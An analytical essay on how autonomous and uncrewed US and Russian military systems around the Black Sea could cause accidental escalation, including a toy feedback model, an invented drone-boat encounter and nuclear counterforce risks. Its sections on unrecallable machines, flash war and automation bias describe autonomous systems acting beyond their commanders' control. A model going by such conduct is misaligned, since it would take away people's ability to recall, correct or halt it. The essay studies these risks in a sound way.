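# Accidental Escalation Between Autonomous Military Systems and the Risk to Stability Between the United States and Russia

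## Terms, forces and the setting of the Black Sea

Accidental escalation is the worsening of a conflict through a mistake, malfunction or unauthorised action that no leader ordered. Strategists have worried about it since the early Cold War, when they feared false alarms and stray bombers. The spread of uncrewed systems, which are aircraft, boats and vehicles with nobody aboard, has added to that worry. The United States and Russia, which together hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, both operate uncrewed systems around the Black Sea. Three NATO members border the sea, as does Ukraine, where Russia began a full-scale invasion in 2022. An uncrewed system there may misclassify an object, lose contact with its operator, or react to another machine in a way that neither side's engineers foresaw.

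### Kinds of escalation

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, sorts escalation by what the acting state intended in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). In deliberate escalation, a state intensifies a conflict on purpose, as when a government that is losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to make its enemy stop. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts intentionally but does not know that its action crosses a line the other side has drawn. A commander might bomb a radar to clear a path for aircraft, unaware that the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack. In accidental escalation, the state does not intend even the action, as when an armed drone's software mistakes a patrol aircraft for a target, the drone fires, and the other side shoots back.

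Writers often use "accidental" and "inadvertent" loosely, or put both under "unintended". Even SIPRI, after drawing the distinction, groups a malfunctioning early-warning system with a conventional strike that happens to damage an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better testing might have stopped the drone, but it would not have helped the commander, who needed to know more about the enemy's radar. A single crisis can also involve accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. For example, a drone could fire by mistake, the victim could retaliate against a base that is more sensitive than it knew, and a president could then decide to raise the stakes.

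Two further terms describe how far such a sequence can go before it becomes nuclear. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to strike first. It depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, because a surprise attack gains nothing if the victim can always strike back. Crisis stability, a narrower term, is the degree to which mutual deterrence holds during a confrontation. Two states that are quite safe from each other in ordinary times may be much less safe in a crisis, when each has forces on alert and little time to check a report. The worst case, according to SIPRI, is that a government believes a nuclear attack is imminent and sees a pre-emptive strike on the opponent's nuclear forces as its best option.

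### Remote control and autonomy

The word "drone" covers machines under very different amounts of human control. A ground crew flies a remotely piloted aircraft and fires its weapons over a radio or satellite link, though much of the flight may be automatic. If the link fails, which engineers call a lost link, a stored program typically makes the aircraft circle or fly home. In wartime, a common cause of lost links is electronic warfare, which involves jamming or faking the signals that sensors, navigation and communications use.

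The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, provides the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The directive is an internal policy of the American military and does not bind other countries. Under its definition, even a simple machine can qualify if it selects and attacks targets on its own. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detected and attacked enemy radar emitters and arguably met the definition.

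A weapon that a person watches and can stop still counts as autonomous, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon may track and rank targets, time its shot and home in by itself, but it engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular flotilla, but not every tank or aircraft of a given model. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to phrases common in public debate: a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for full autonomy.

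The distinction can be unclear in practice. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect an uncrewed vessel by firing at equipment rather than people. A supervised gun on an American drone boat that shoots at approaching drones could therefore enter service without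 that senior review. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones, however automated their flight.

The Department of Defense also defines failure broadly to include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and situations that nobody anticipated. Its stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while carrying out the mission. That is a reasonable standard for a military, but it means the Pentagon accepts some risk of unintended engagements as a matter of policy.

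In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text remains the public reference. Its successor may well be more permissive. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and states that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous ones.

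### What the two militaries field

Most uncrewed systems in service on either side still depend heavily on people. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike with one small first-person-view drone takes a crew of three to six. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the operator, most of these drones crash or drift off course.

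The most important American aircraft around the Black Sea are the MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry missiles, and the RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed high-altitude surveillance aircraft. Both are remotely piloted or supervised from the ground. American warships have for decades carried defensive guns, such as the Phalanx, that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically under supervision. Newer weapons are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. According to Just Security, the Altius remains semi-autonomous because of a choice about how to run it. A military could therefore make such a weapon autonomous by changing a setting or an order, and an opponent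 could not detect the change on radar.

It is not publicly known whether the United States has any fully autonomous offensive weapon. Just Security found no reports of one in use, but also no direct official statement that none exists. An unnamed Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV carried, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That comes close to a denial, but one unnamed official's statement is weak evidence either way. Some projects under way might produce such a weapon, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

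In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for 10 of the more than 300 AI projects in development at the Pentagon. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is limited evidence of how carefully the Pentagon is building these systems, because the sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are more worrying than those about risks, because a careful team should identify risks.

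Russia's most numerous long-range drone is the Shahed type, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. CSIS counts about 5,300 launched at Ukraine in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch. It has no operator link to lose, and it is not autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, because a person chose the target. A false navigation signal can still send it into a neighbouring country.

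Claims that Russia has gone further centre on the V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that searches or waits over an area and then crashes into a target. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and Just Security says it has been in use since February 2025 and can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Early in its paper, CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but near the end it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". This inconsistency arises partly because CSIS sets a higher standard than the Pentagon. It requires a machine that plans its own route, navigates without satellites and decides how to strike, while a much cruder weapon could meet the Pentagon's test of selecting and engaging a target. Russia probably has a weapon capable of full autonomy in the Pentagon's sense,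 but the evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, its enemy, and how often the weapon operates in that mode is unknown. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that, according to SIPRI, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

As part of the American response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November requires the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January and the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed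 systems quickly, and to win "the cost exchange" by destroying targets that cost more than the weapons used against them. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), Hegseth argues that cheap, precise, mass-produced weapons now threaten the expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles on which the United States has long relied.

Sources disagree about how much of this needs Congress's approval. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law, and that only the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Pentagon group that CSIS expected to form the core of such a command already has funding. It began in late 2025 with $225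 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. If the plan works, American forces will operate far more uncrewed systems by the end of the decade, and those systems will meet Russian ones more often.

### Why the Black Sea matters

Six states border the Black Sea: Russia, Ukraine, Georgia, and the NATO members Turkey, Bulgaria and Romania. Russia's main naval base there was at Sevastopol in Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014. Ukrainian missiles and explosive drone boats have since driven much of the fleet east to Novorossiysk. Ukraine did this with hardly any conventional navy. Uncrewed boats are now an ordinary part of warfare in the area.

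The only way into the Black Sea from the open ocean is through the Turkish straits, the Bosporus and the Dardanelles. The Montreux Convention of 1936 gives Turkey control over the passage of warships. In peacetime, states without a Black Sea coast may not keep a warship there for more than 21 days, and their ships together may not normally exceed 30,000 tons, roughly three American destroyers. In a war to which Turkey is not a party, Article 19 closes the straits to the belligerents' warships, except those returning to their home bases. Turkey applied that article at the end of February 2022 and also asked all other states to keep their warships away. This request goes beyond the wording of Article 19, but NATO's members have respected it. In January 2024 Turkey refused passage to two minehunters that Britain had donated to Ukraine.

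American destroyers visited regularly until late 2021, but the closure ended those visits. It has also stopped Russia from replacing its losses with large ships from other fleets. The convention's limits on tonnage and length of stay do not apply to aircraft that take off from land, and Reapers based in Romania and Global Hawks based in Sicily can reach the area without passing through the straits that Turkey controls. Aircraft and drones have therefore become the main American presence in the area. An encounter with Russian forces may well involve an American drone, as it did in March 2023, when a Russian fighter struck a Reaper and the United States lost the aircraft.

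### Territorial waters and airspace

A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial waters, which reach up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the shore, and over the airspace above them. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through these waters, but foreign aircraft have no such right to fly over them. A military drone that enters this airspace without permission violates the state's territory just as it would over land.

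The exclusive economic zone extends from the edge of the territorial sea to as far as 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state has the rights to the fish and gas there but cannot exclude foreign ships or aircraft. The airspace above the zone is international, so any country's military may fly in it. The Black Sea is so narrow that no part of it lies beyond these zones. A Russian drone may therefore fly 50 miles off Romania's coast, inside Romania's economic zone, and an American drone may fly 50 miles off Russia's.

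Russia claims the waters and airspace around Crimea, while the United States and most other governments regard them as Ukrainian. Russia has also declared restricted areas for its war, which the United States does not accept as limits on its flights. An American crew may therefore be certain that its drone is in international airspace while a Russian pilot is certain that it is trespassing. This disagreement creates a risk of inadvertent escalation even when every machine works properly.

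### NATO's Article 5

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each ally must then assist with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey are NATO members on the Black Sea, so the United States has a stake in accidents there even when no American equipment is involved. Drone incidents on and near allied territory became more frequent in 2026.

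Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges members to help an ally under armed attack, but each government decides what help is necessary, and the allies act together only by consensus. They have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A stray drone that crashes in a Romanian field violates Romania's sovereignty, but few governments would call it an armed attack, a term the treaty does not define. The more likely response is consultations under Article 4, which any member that feels threatened can request.

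Geography limits Article 5 as well. For ships and aircraft, Article 6 confines the guarantee to allied territory, the Mediterranean, the North Atlantic and certain areas that allied forces occupied in 1949. It does not name the Black Sea. An attack on a Romanian port would clearly qualify, but the loss of an American drone in international airspace off Crimea probably would not. The allies would disagree over whether the treaty covered a strike on a gas platform in Romania's economic zone, outside its territorial waters.

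## How errors and interactions between machines could start an escalation

An accident between two armed forces becomes an escalation only when one of them responds to it. Six mechanisms could cause the accident, the response or both: a malfunction, a program that no longer suits the situation, feedback between opposing systems, a machine that its owner cannot recall, doubt about whether anyone ordered an act, and exchanges too fast for people to review. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described most of them in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security. They drew their evidence from software in other fields and from older military history, because they had no clash between autonomous weapons to study.

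### Malfunction and misidentification

In the simplest chain of events, a radar or camera picks up an unclear object, the software puts it in the wrong category, the weapon's rules allow fire at that category, and the other side loses an aircraft. Such errors are most likely in conditions that the developers' data did not cover, and CNAS points out that militaries often lack large data sets for rare events or a fast-changing battlefield. An error can also raise tension without a shot being fired, for example when a drone follows a false navigation signal across a border.

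Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the damage from a fault depends on how long it lasts before someone corrects it. An operator who must approve each engagement has a chance to catch the error every time, while one who only supervises must first notice the problem, work out what is wrong and intervene. With no supervisor, the weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. If hundreds of boats run the same software, they all have the same fault, and similar conditions could trigger it in many places at once.

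Better engineering makes such failures rarer, but Scharre doubts that it can eliminate them. He relies on the American sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which concerns systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody can list in advance, and tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before people can step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable over a long enough period, even if they are rare.

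The standard example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A pressure-release valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

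Autonomous weapons in war will probably produce more surprises than a power plant, where everyone wants safe operation. An enemy will jam the weapons, feed them false data and look for predictable behaviour to exploit. Each side also conceals its software, so neither can test how the two systems will behave together. But the theory gives no accident rate, and Scharre accepts that designers often cannot estimate one. The theory supports the claim that some autonomous weapons will eventually attack the wrong target, but it does not show that a war will follow.

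The number of encounters matters as much as the reliability of each machine. If the chance of a dangerous misidentification is 1 in 10,000 per encounter, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 1,000 encounters and about 63% over 10,000. A military that replaces a few expensive aircraft with thousands of cheap drones could therefore have more accidents even if each drone is safer than each aircraft was.

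### Programs that no longer suit the situation

A machine can also do exactly what its program requires and still start a crisis. For example, a commander might set a rule for the situation that seems likely. If the situation changes, the machine will still apply the rule, and the other side could see its action as hostile. Testing may not catch the problem, because the machine meets its specification.

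CNAS notes that human forces in disputed areas receive vague instructions, such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A ship's captain can work out what that means when a foreign vessel comes too close, and can ignore an order that no longer makes sense. But a commander who sends an autonomous system has to fix its responses in advance and cannot foresee every case.

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes a hypothetical naval blockade by machines that attack any foreign platform within a set distance. Sacks considers the blockade fairly stable if the weapons work predictably and the opponent knows where the boundary is, because the opponent can then stay outside it. This assumes that the opponent would cross only on purpose. However, a ship with a failed engine could drift across the boundary, or a drone with faulty navigation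 could fly over it. A human sentry would probably hold fire in such cases, while the program would attack.

This contrast between people and machines is less sharp than it was in 2021. Today's language models interpret vague instructions well. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Scharre, the interviewer suggested that a language model might be trained to act cautiously and understand the stakes. Scharre accepted that AI systems might come to understand the consequences of escalation as people do, but preferred not to rely on it. Cheap drones and boats also mostly run much simpler software than language models.

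### Feedback between opposing systems

Two systems that are each acceptable alone can make a situation worse together. For example, one machine moves closer or switches on a targeting radar, the other treats this as a threat and raises its own readiness, and the first reacts to that. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a political crisis. Each must react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second or risk destruction. If the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, that could start the shooting.

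A rule against shooting first would not fully prevent accidental escalation. Even if both sides program their machines to fire only when fired upon, one machine could falsely detect an attack and fire, and the other would then fire back under the same rule.

Runaway feedback between simple programs has already happened in commerce. Altmann and Sauer describe two Amazon booksellers whose software set each seller's prices based on the other's. In April 2011, this drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Neither program had malfunctioned. Nobody was monitoring the prices, so they rose for weeks before one of the sellers noticed and intervened.

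Human suspicion can also cause escalation. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, applies an older theory by the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to three causes. The first is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive precautions look to another like preparations for attack. The second is the fog of war, or commanders' uncertainty about what is happening. The third is offensive military doctrine. Johnson argues that AI worsens all three by speeding up actions and reactions, adding doubtful information and making conventional attacks on nuclear forces seem more feasible.

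Johnson also uses the Cold War image of escalation as a ladder, whose best-known version had 44 rungs. Rivals need a rough idea of where the other side places each act on the ladder, and they have had little time to form one for acts involving uncrewed systems. A government that shoots down a drone may consider it a minor step because nobody dies, while the drone's owner may consider it an attack on its armed forces. The argument is theoretical, and Johnson acknowledges that some of the article's claims, such as those about how disinformation would affect a nuclear crisis, are untested.

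### A simple model of feedback

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any real weapon. Let *x* and *y* be the alert levels of sides X and Y. Zero is a routine patrol, and higher numbers stand for switching on radars, readying weapons and shooting. Side X sets its level to *a* times Y's level, plus an error *e* from a faulty sensor. Side Y sets its level to *b* times X's level. After one full round, X's new level is therefore *ab* times its old level, plus *e*.

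If *ab* is below 1, each echo of the error is smaller than the last. If the error persists, the level settles at *e*/(1 − *ab*), which is about 2.8 times the error when *a* = *b* = 0.8. If the sensor recovers after one false reading, the disturbance dies away. If *ab* is above 1, each echo is larger than the last, so even a single false reading keeps growing. With *a* = *b* = 1.1, it grows by 21% a round and becomes nearly seven times as large in ten rounds.

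| *a* | *b* | *ab* | X's level ten rounds after a single error of 1 | X's level after ten rounds if the error of 1 persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 | 34 |

The middle rows show why neither side can judge the danger alone. Side X responds strongly in both rows, but whether the error dies out depends on a small difference in Y's settings, which Y keeps secret.

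Delay does not change how much an error grows per round. When *ab* is 1.21, an error doubles in just under four rounds, whether a round takes a second or an hour. But if each round takes an hour instead of a second, ten rounds take ten hours instead of ten seconds, which gives someone time to telephone the other side.

A cap on one side's response limits escalation on both sides. Suppose X's rules hold its machines at level 5, below the level at which they would fire. After a single error of 1, X reaches its cap in the ninth round and Y levels off at 5.5. Both sides' machines stay on alert until a person stands them down, and X has to accept a slightly lower level than Y's.

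A human pause helps only if people use it well. Suppose that X's officers review the exchange after five rounds, when the level is 2.6. If they recognise the error and halve their response, *ab* falls to about 0.6 and the level drops below 0.6 within three more rounds. If they wait and then carry on as before, growth resumes from 2.6. If they are alarmed and raise *a* to 1.5, the level starts growing by 65% a round. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* similarly argues that human involvement may only delay escalation, and may even add to it, unless something can halt the machines on all sides.

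Their remedy resembles the automatic trading halts that stock exchanges use. A treaty would require every side's systems to scale back offensive action while continuing surveillance whenever an agreed measure of escalation rose too quickly. They concede that the main difficulty is that nobody controls a battlefield the way an exchange controls its own halts. An aggressor might also achieve its aims while staying just below the threshold.

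The model leaves out a great deal, including that real responses come in steps, people change their minds, and forces run out of weapons. Its main use is to show that a system can pass every test by itself and still be unstable when it interacts with another.

### Machines that nobody can recall

Militaries want autonomy partly because it lets a drone continue its mission without a radio link. But without that link, its operators may be unable to call it back. If jamming or distance cuts the link and leaders then agree to stop fighting, the drone could still attack, and the other side may conclude that the ceasefire was a trick.

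CNAS compares this with the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815. British and American troops fought it two weeks after negotiators signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not reached them. Leaders have never had perfect control over distant forces. With a small attack drone, the problem would last for minutes or hours, until the battery or fuel ran out. It could last much longer at sea. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Ukraine's Magura V7 boat, which carries anti-aircraft missiles, can wait for aircraft for days.

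Commanders in a heavily jammed area have a strong reason to let machines keep fighting autonomously after they lose contact. The obvious safeguard is to have every machine hold fire or return home instead, but the enemy could then disable a whole force with a jammer. Jamming also prevents commanders from recalling machines that keep fighting.

### Doubt about who gave the order

After a machine opens fire, the state it attacked has to decide whether the cause was an order, an error or a local commander's initiative. CNAS notes that human forces create the same doubt, but autonomy adds to it because the machine may do something that nobody intended. The other government's claim that the attack was an accident would not remove the doubt, since a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. The government that owns the machine may not know the cause either, if it has lost contact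 with the machine or if nobody can reconstruct why the software classified the target as it did.

The political background can matter more than the incident. Suppose officials see a 1-in-1,000 chance that the other side is planning an attack. They assume that a planned attack would certainly begin with a strike on a drone, and that if no attack is planned, there is a 1-in-20 chance of a drone being struck by accident. If a drone is then struck, they should raise their estimate of a planned attack to about 2%. If they had started at 10% because of a crisis, the same incident should raise it to about 69%. These figures are also invented, but they show that reasonable people could dismiss an accident in a quiet month and prepare for war over an identical one in a tense month.

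Procedures for explaining such incidents would help. In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, published in Foreign Affairs, Kahn (2023) observed that states had no established protocol for an accident involving an autonomous system, and called for a framework that would give the parties a way to de-escalate.

### Exchanges too fast for review

Scharre's best-known argument, made in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) and in later work, combines several of these problems under the name "flash war". He argues that because reacting first is an advantage, if one side lets machines decide faster than people can, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, even if the decisions are poor and they would rather keep control. Eventually the machines interact too fast for anyone to follow. An error could then spread as losses did in the stock market crash of May 2010, when automated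 trading helped to drive prices down within minutes. Nobody has the authority to halt a war the way regulators can suspend trading in a falling share.

The argument identifies a real incentive to adopt faster machines. As CNAS recounts, Robert Work asked while deputy secretary of defense how the United States would respond if its competitors adopted machines that decided faster, even if badly. The comparison with markets is looser, because traders' programs can exchange contracts thousands of times a second at almost no cost, while drones have to fly to their targets and missiles run out. CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) says that the competition will probably end in war at machine speed and beyond human control. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, however, Scharre expected this change to take several decades and described today's machine-speed combat as a narrow area,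 mainly defence against missiles, rockets and artillery.

Speed can undermine human control even while people still make the decisions. Altmann and Sauer point out that in Cold War false alarms, officers had roughly 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles, and hours for bombers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes a scenario in which an AI system tells a commander that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania. The system proposes several responses, and with only minutes to decide, the commander may simply approve one.

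Experimental evidence supports that worry. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites work by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. People without the aid performed better. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when fully valid indicators contradicted it. This tendency to trust machines too much is called automation bias. Requiring a human to approve each shot does little good if that person approves whatever the system recommends.

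### An invented encounter in the Black Sea

Armed uncrewed boats already threaten aircraft in the Black Sea. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that a Magura V7 under human control shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters in May 2025, and AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* mentions Russian helicopters among the aircraft hit by Ukrainian boats. The mechanisms are easier to judge in combination, so the fictional encounter below combines them. It assumes that Russia has built a boat similar to the Magura V7 and given it an automatic mode.

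1. At 09:00 an American surveillance drone is circling below the clouds in international airspace, 60 nautical miles off Crimea. Ukrainian drones approach Sevastopol, and a Russian unit on the coast starts jamming radio links and transmitting false navigation signals. The unit's commander could stop the chain here by checking for other aircraft within range and limiting the jamming.
2. The American drone loses its link at 09:02. Its stored program turns it towards home, but the false signals have shifted its estimate of its position, and it flies towards Crimea at 200 knots. Its crew could report the lost link at once. Their superiors could then warn Russia through a deconfliction channel, a direct line between militaries for avoiding or explaining dangerous encounters.
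3. At about 09:10 the drone comes within five nautical miles of a Russian armed boat, 30 nautical miles from the coast. The jamming has cut the boat's link as well. When out of contact, the boat fires at any aircraft that comes this close without a friendly identification signal. The officer who approved that setting before the patrol could have chosen to make the boat hold fire.
4. The boat launches a missile eight seconds later and destroys the drone. Nobody can intervene at this point.
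5. By 09:30 the crew of another American aircraft have reported the launch. Russian commanders do not know what happened, because the boat cannot send a report. A Russian officer could admit this over the direct line, and American leaders could decide to wait for evidence.
6. At 10:00 the United States sends a second drone, with fighters, to look for wreckage. Russia sends up fighters to watch them. The jamming continues, and the boat has one missile left. The American commander could keep the aircraft outside the area, or the Russian commander could pause the jamming for long enough to reach the boat and disarm it.
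7. The boat shoots down the second drone at 10:40. Officials in Washington now suspect a campaign against American aircraft and discuss a strike on the jamming unit, which is on land that Russia regards as its own. A strike would be deliberate escalation, and the president could refuse to order it.

People could interrupt this sequence at six of its seven steps. The other step lasts eight seconds. But several of the interruptions would create a military disadvantage. Less jamming would help Ukrainian drones reach Sevastopol, and a boat that holds fire whenever it loses contact is easy to destroy. The calls in steps 2 and 5 would create the least disadvantage, and they need a working line and some willingness to believe the person at the other end.

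### Why most chains break, and when they might not

A sceptic could reply that real chains of escalation nearly always stop before war. Commanders do not want weapons that start wars by themselves. Drones and missiles have limited range, and a boat with two missiles can shoot down at most two aircraft. Governments usually take hours or days to decide on retaliation, which leaves time to find out what happened. The United States and Russia did not go to war after a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper drone in March 2023.

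Horowitz argues that leaders try to avoid limiting their own options, that militaries test their systems, and that a weapon with serious safety flaws is a poor weapon. Soldiers can also be more cautious about new technology than its performance justifies. In a survey from about a decade ago, troops on the ground preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities. Automation might even slow a crisis if faster detection of a launch gave leaders more time to think.

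Horowitz, however, writes mainly about nuclear weapons and early warning, where the case for caution is overwhelming. A state that loses cheap boats every week has less reason to be careful with them. In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that militaries arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind. Russia has been at war in Ukraine since 2022, and they wrote that the pressure to skip tests is strongest just before and during wars.

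Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. The danger is greatest in the first stage, if a military deploys a system widely before learning its limits. Horowitz also says there is not enough evidence to decide between the optimistic and pessimistic accounts.

Limited range does less to contain an escalation when many machines operate close together with the same software. Slow political decisions help only if leaders use the time to correct the mistake. Leaders may instead face public pressure to respond while a communications channel is broken and they have a false account of what happened. They may also lose that time altogether if either side fears it will miss the chance to strike first by waiting.

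The sceptic is therefore probably right that machines alone would not take the United States and Russia from a lost drone to a major war in minutes. The objection is much less convincing against a slower sequence, in which machines cause one or two local losses during an existing crisis and commanders and political leaders misread them. The sceptic counts on these people to stop the escalation, but here they would continue it.

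## How a local clash could weaken nuclear stability between the United States and Russia

The loss of a drone would not by itself give the United States or Russia a reason to use nuclear weapons. A local clash would become far more dangerous if it convinced either government that its nuclear forces were under threat. Autonomous weapons could encourage that belief even when they work as intended. The escalation would then be inadvertent, even if an accident started the clash.

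### Four pathways to escalation

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary for the American research institute RAND, Burgess Laird described four ways autonomous weapons could lead to a wider war. One is fear of sudden attack. A state facing swarms that can attack at machine speed may fear losing much of its force before its leaders can respond, even if the swarms never attack or don't work very well. That fear gives it a reason to attack first. If fighting has already begun, the fear of losing quickly could push the state to escalate, possibly as far as nuclear use.

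Military action could also move faster than political decisions. American officers try to act faster than an enemy can observe, decide and respond. This speed is an advantage against a state like Iraq or Serbia, but the leaders of a nuclear-armed state might have to choose their next step before anyone could offer them a way out. Laird cites the scholar Alexander George, who saw a basic tension between the effectiveness commanders want and the control political leaders need.

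Laird worries most about conventional counterforce, the use of non-nuclear weapons against an opponent's nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. Russia already sees American precision weapons as this kind of threat, backed by missile defences to stop whatever Russia could still launch in return. Autonomous weapons would make the threat look larger.

Finally, machines could misread restraint. A government that wants to calm a conflict may scale back operations and hope the other side notices. Software written to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to the lull by attacking. It could also treat a show of resolve as preparation for an assault. Laird accepts that people often misread such signals too.

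These arguments are about future wars, and some depend on design choices that engineers have yet to make. A military could, for example, program its machines to hold fire when the enemy does. Fear of sudden attack depends on large, capable swarms, which neither the United States nor Russia has yet used against the other. By contrast, the concern about counterforce requires only an American attack on a target that also matters to Russia's nuclear forces, and American commanders would have good reasons to attack such targets in a conventional war.

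### Kaliningrad and targets with two uses

Laird illustrates the problem with a hypothetical war in the Baltic region around 2030. Russia has invaded, and NATO is trying to expel its troops. Kaliningrad, Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, contains air defences and command posts that help Russia fight the war. NATO sends autonomous swarms to suppress them. NATO considers this an ordinary part of a conventional campaign, but Russian leaders could see it as the start of an effort to break up the air defence and command networks that their strategic nuclear arsenal relies on. If they did, they would feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still could.

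The scenario applies an argument about China to Russia. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, asked whether a conventional war with the United States could lead China to use nuclear weapons. Nicola Leveringhaus summarises the framework in a review, *Article Review 85* (2017). It covers four kinds of target:

- nuclear weapons and their components;
- the missiles, submarines and aircraft that deliver them;
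- conventional forces that support them;
- networks for command, communication and surveillance.

The risk of nuclear escalation grows where conventional and nuclear missiles share bases, or where one command network serves both. Nuclear weapons may discourage states from starting a war, but a threat to those weapons during a war gives their owner a reason to escalate. Talmadge concluded that China might come to see limited nuclear use as its least bad option, despite its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

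Talmadge also found reasons for reassurance. American conventional attacks in a war over Taiwan would probably not directly threaten China's intercontinental missiles, and China has backup command arrangements. The argument therefore depends on what Chinese leaders would believe, which Leveringhaus considers the least developed part of the argument. The evidence comes mostly from scholars and retired officers, and historians have not fully explored the archives on the main historical case, a 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. Dennis Blair, a retired American admiral, objected in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that the threshold for nuclear use is very high, and that Talmadge assumed the United States would begin with a full-scale air and missile assault. That objection is even stronger for a clash over a drone in the Black Sea, which would start with far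 less force than either war.

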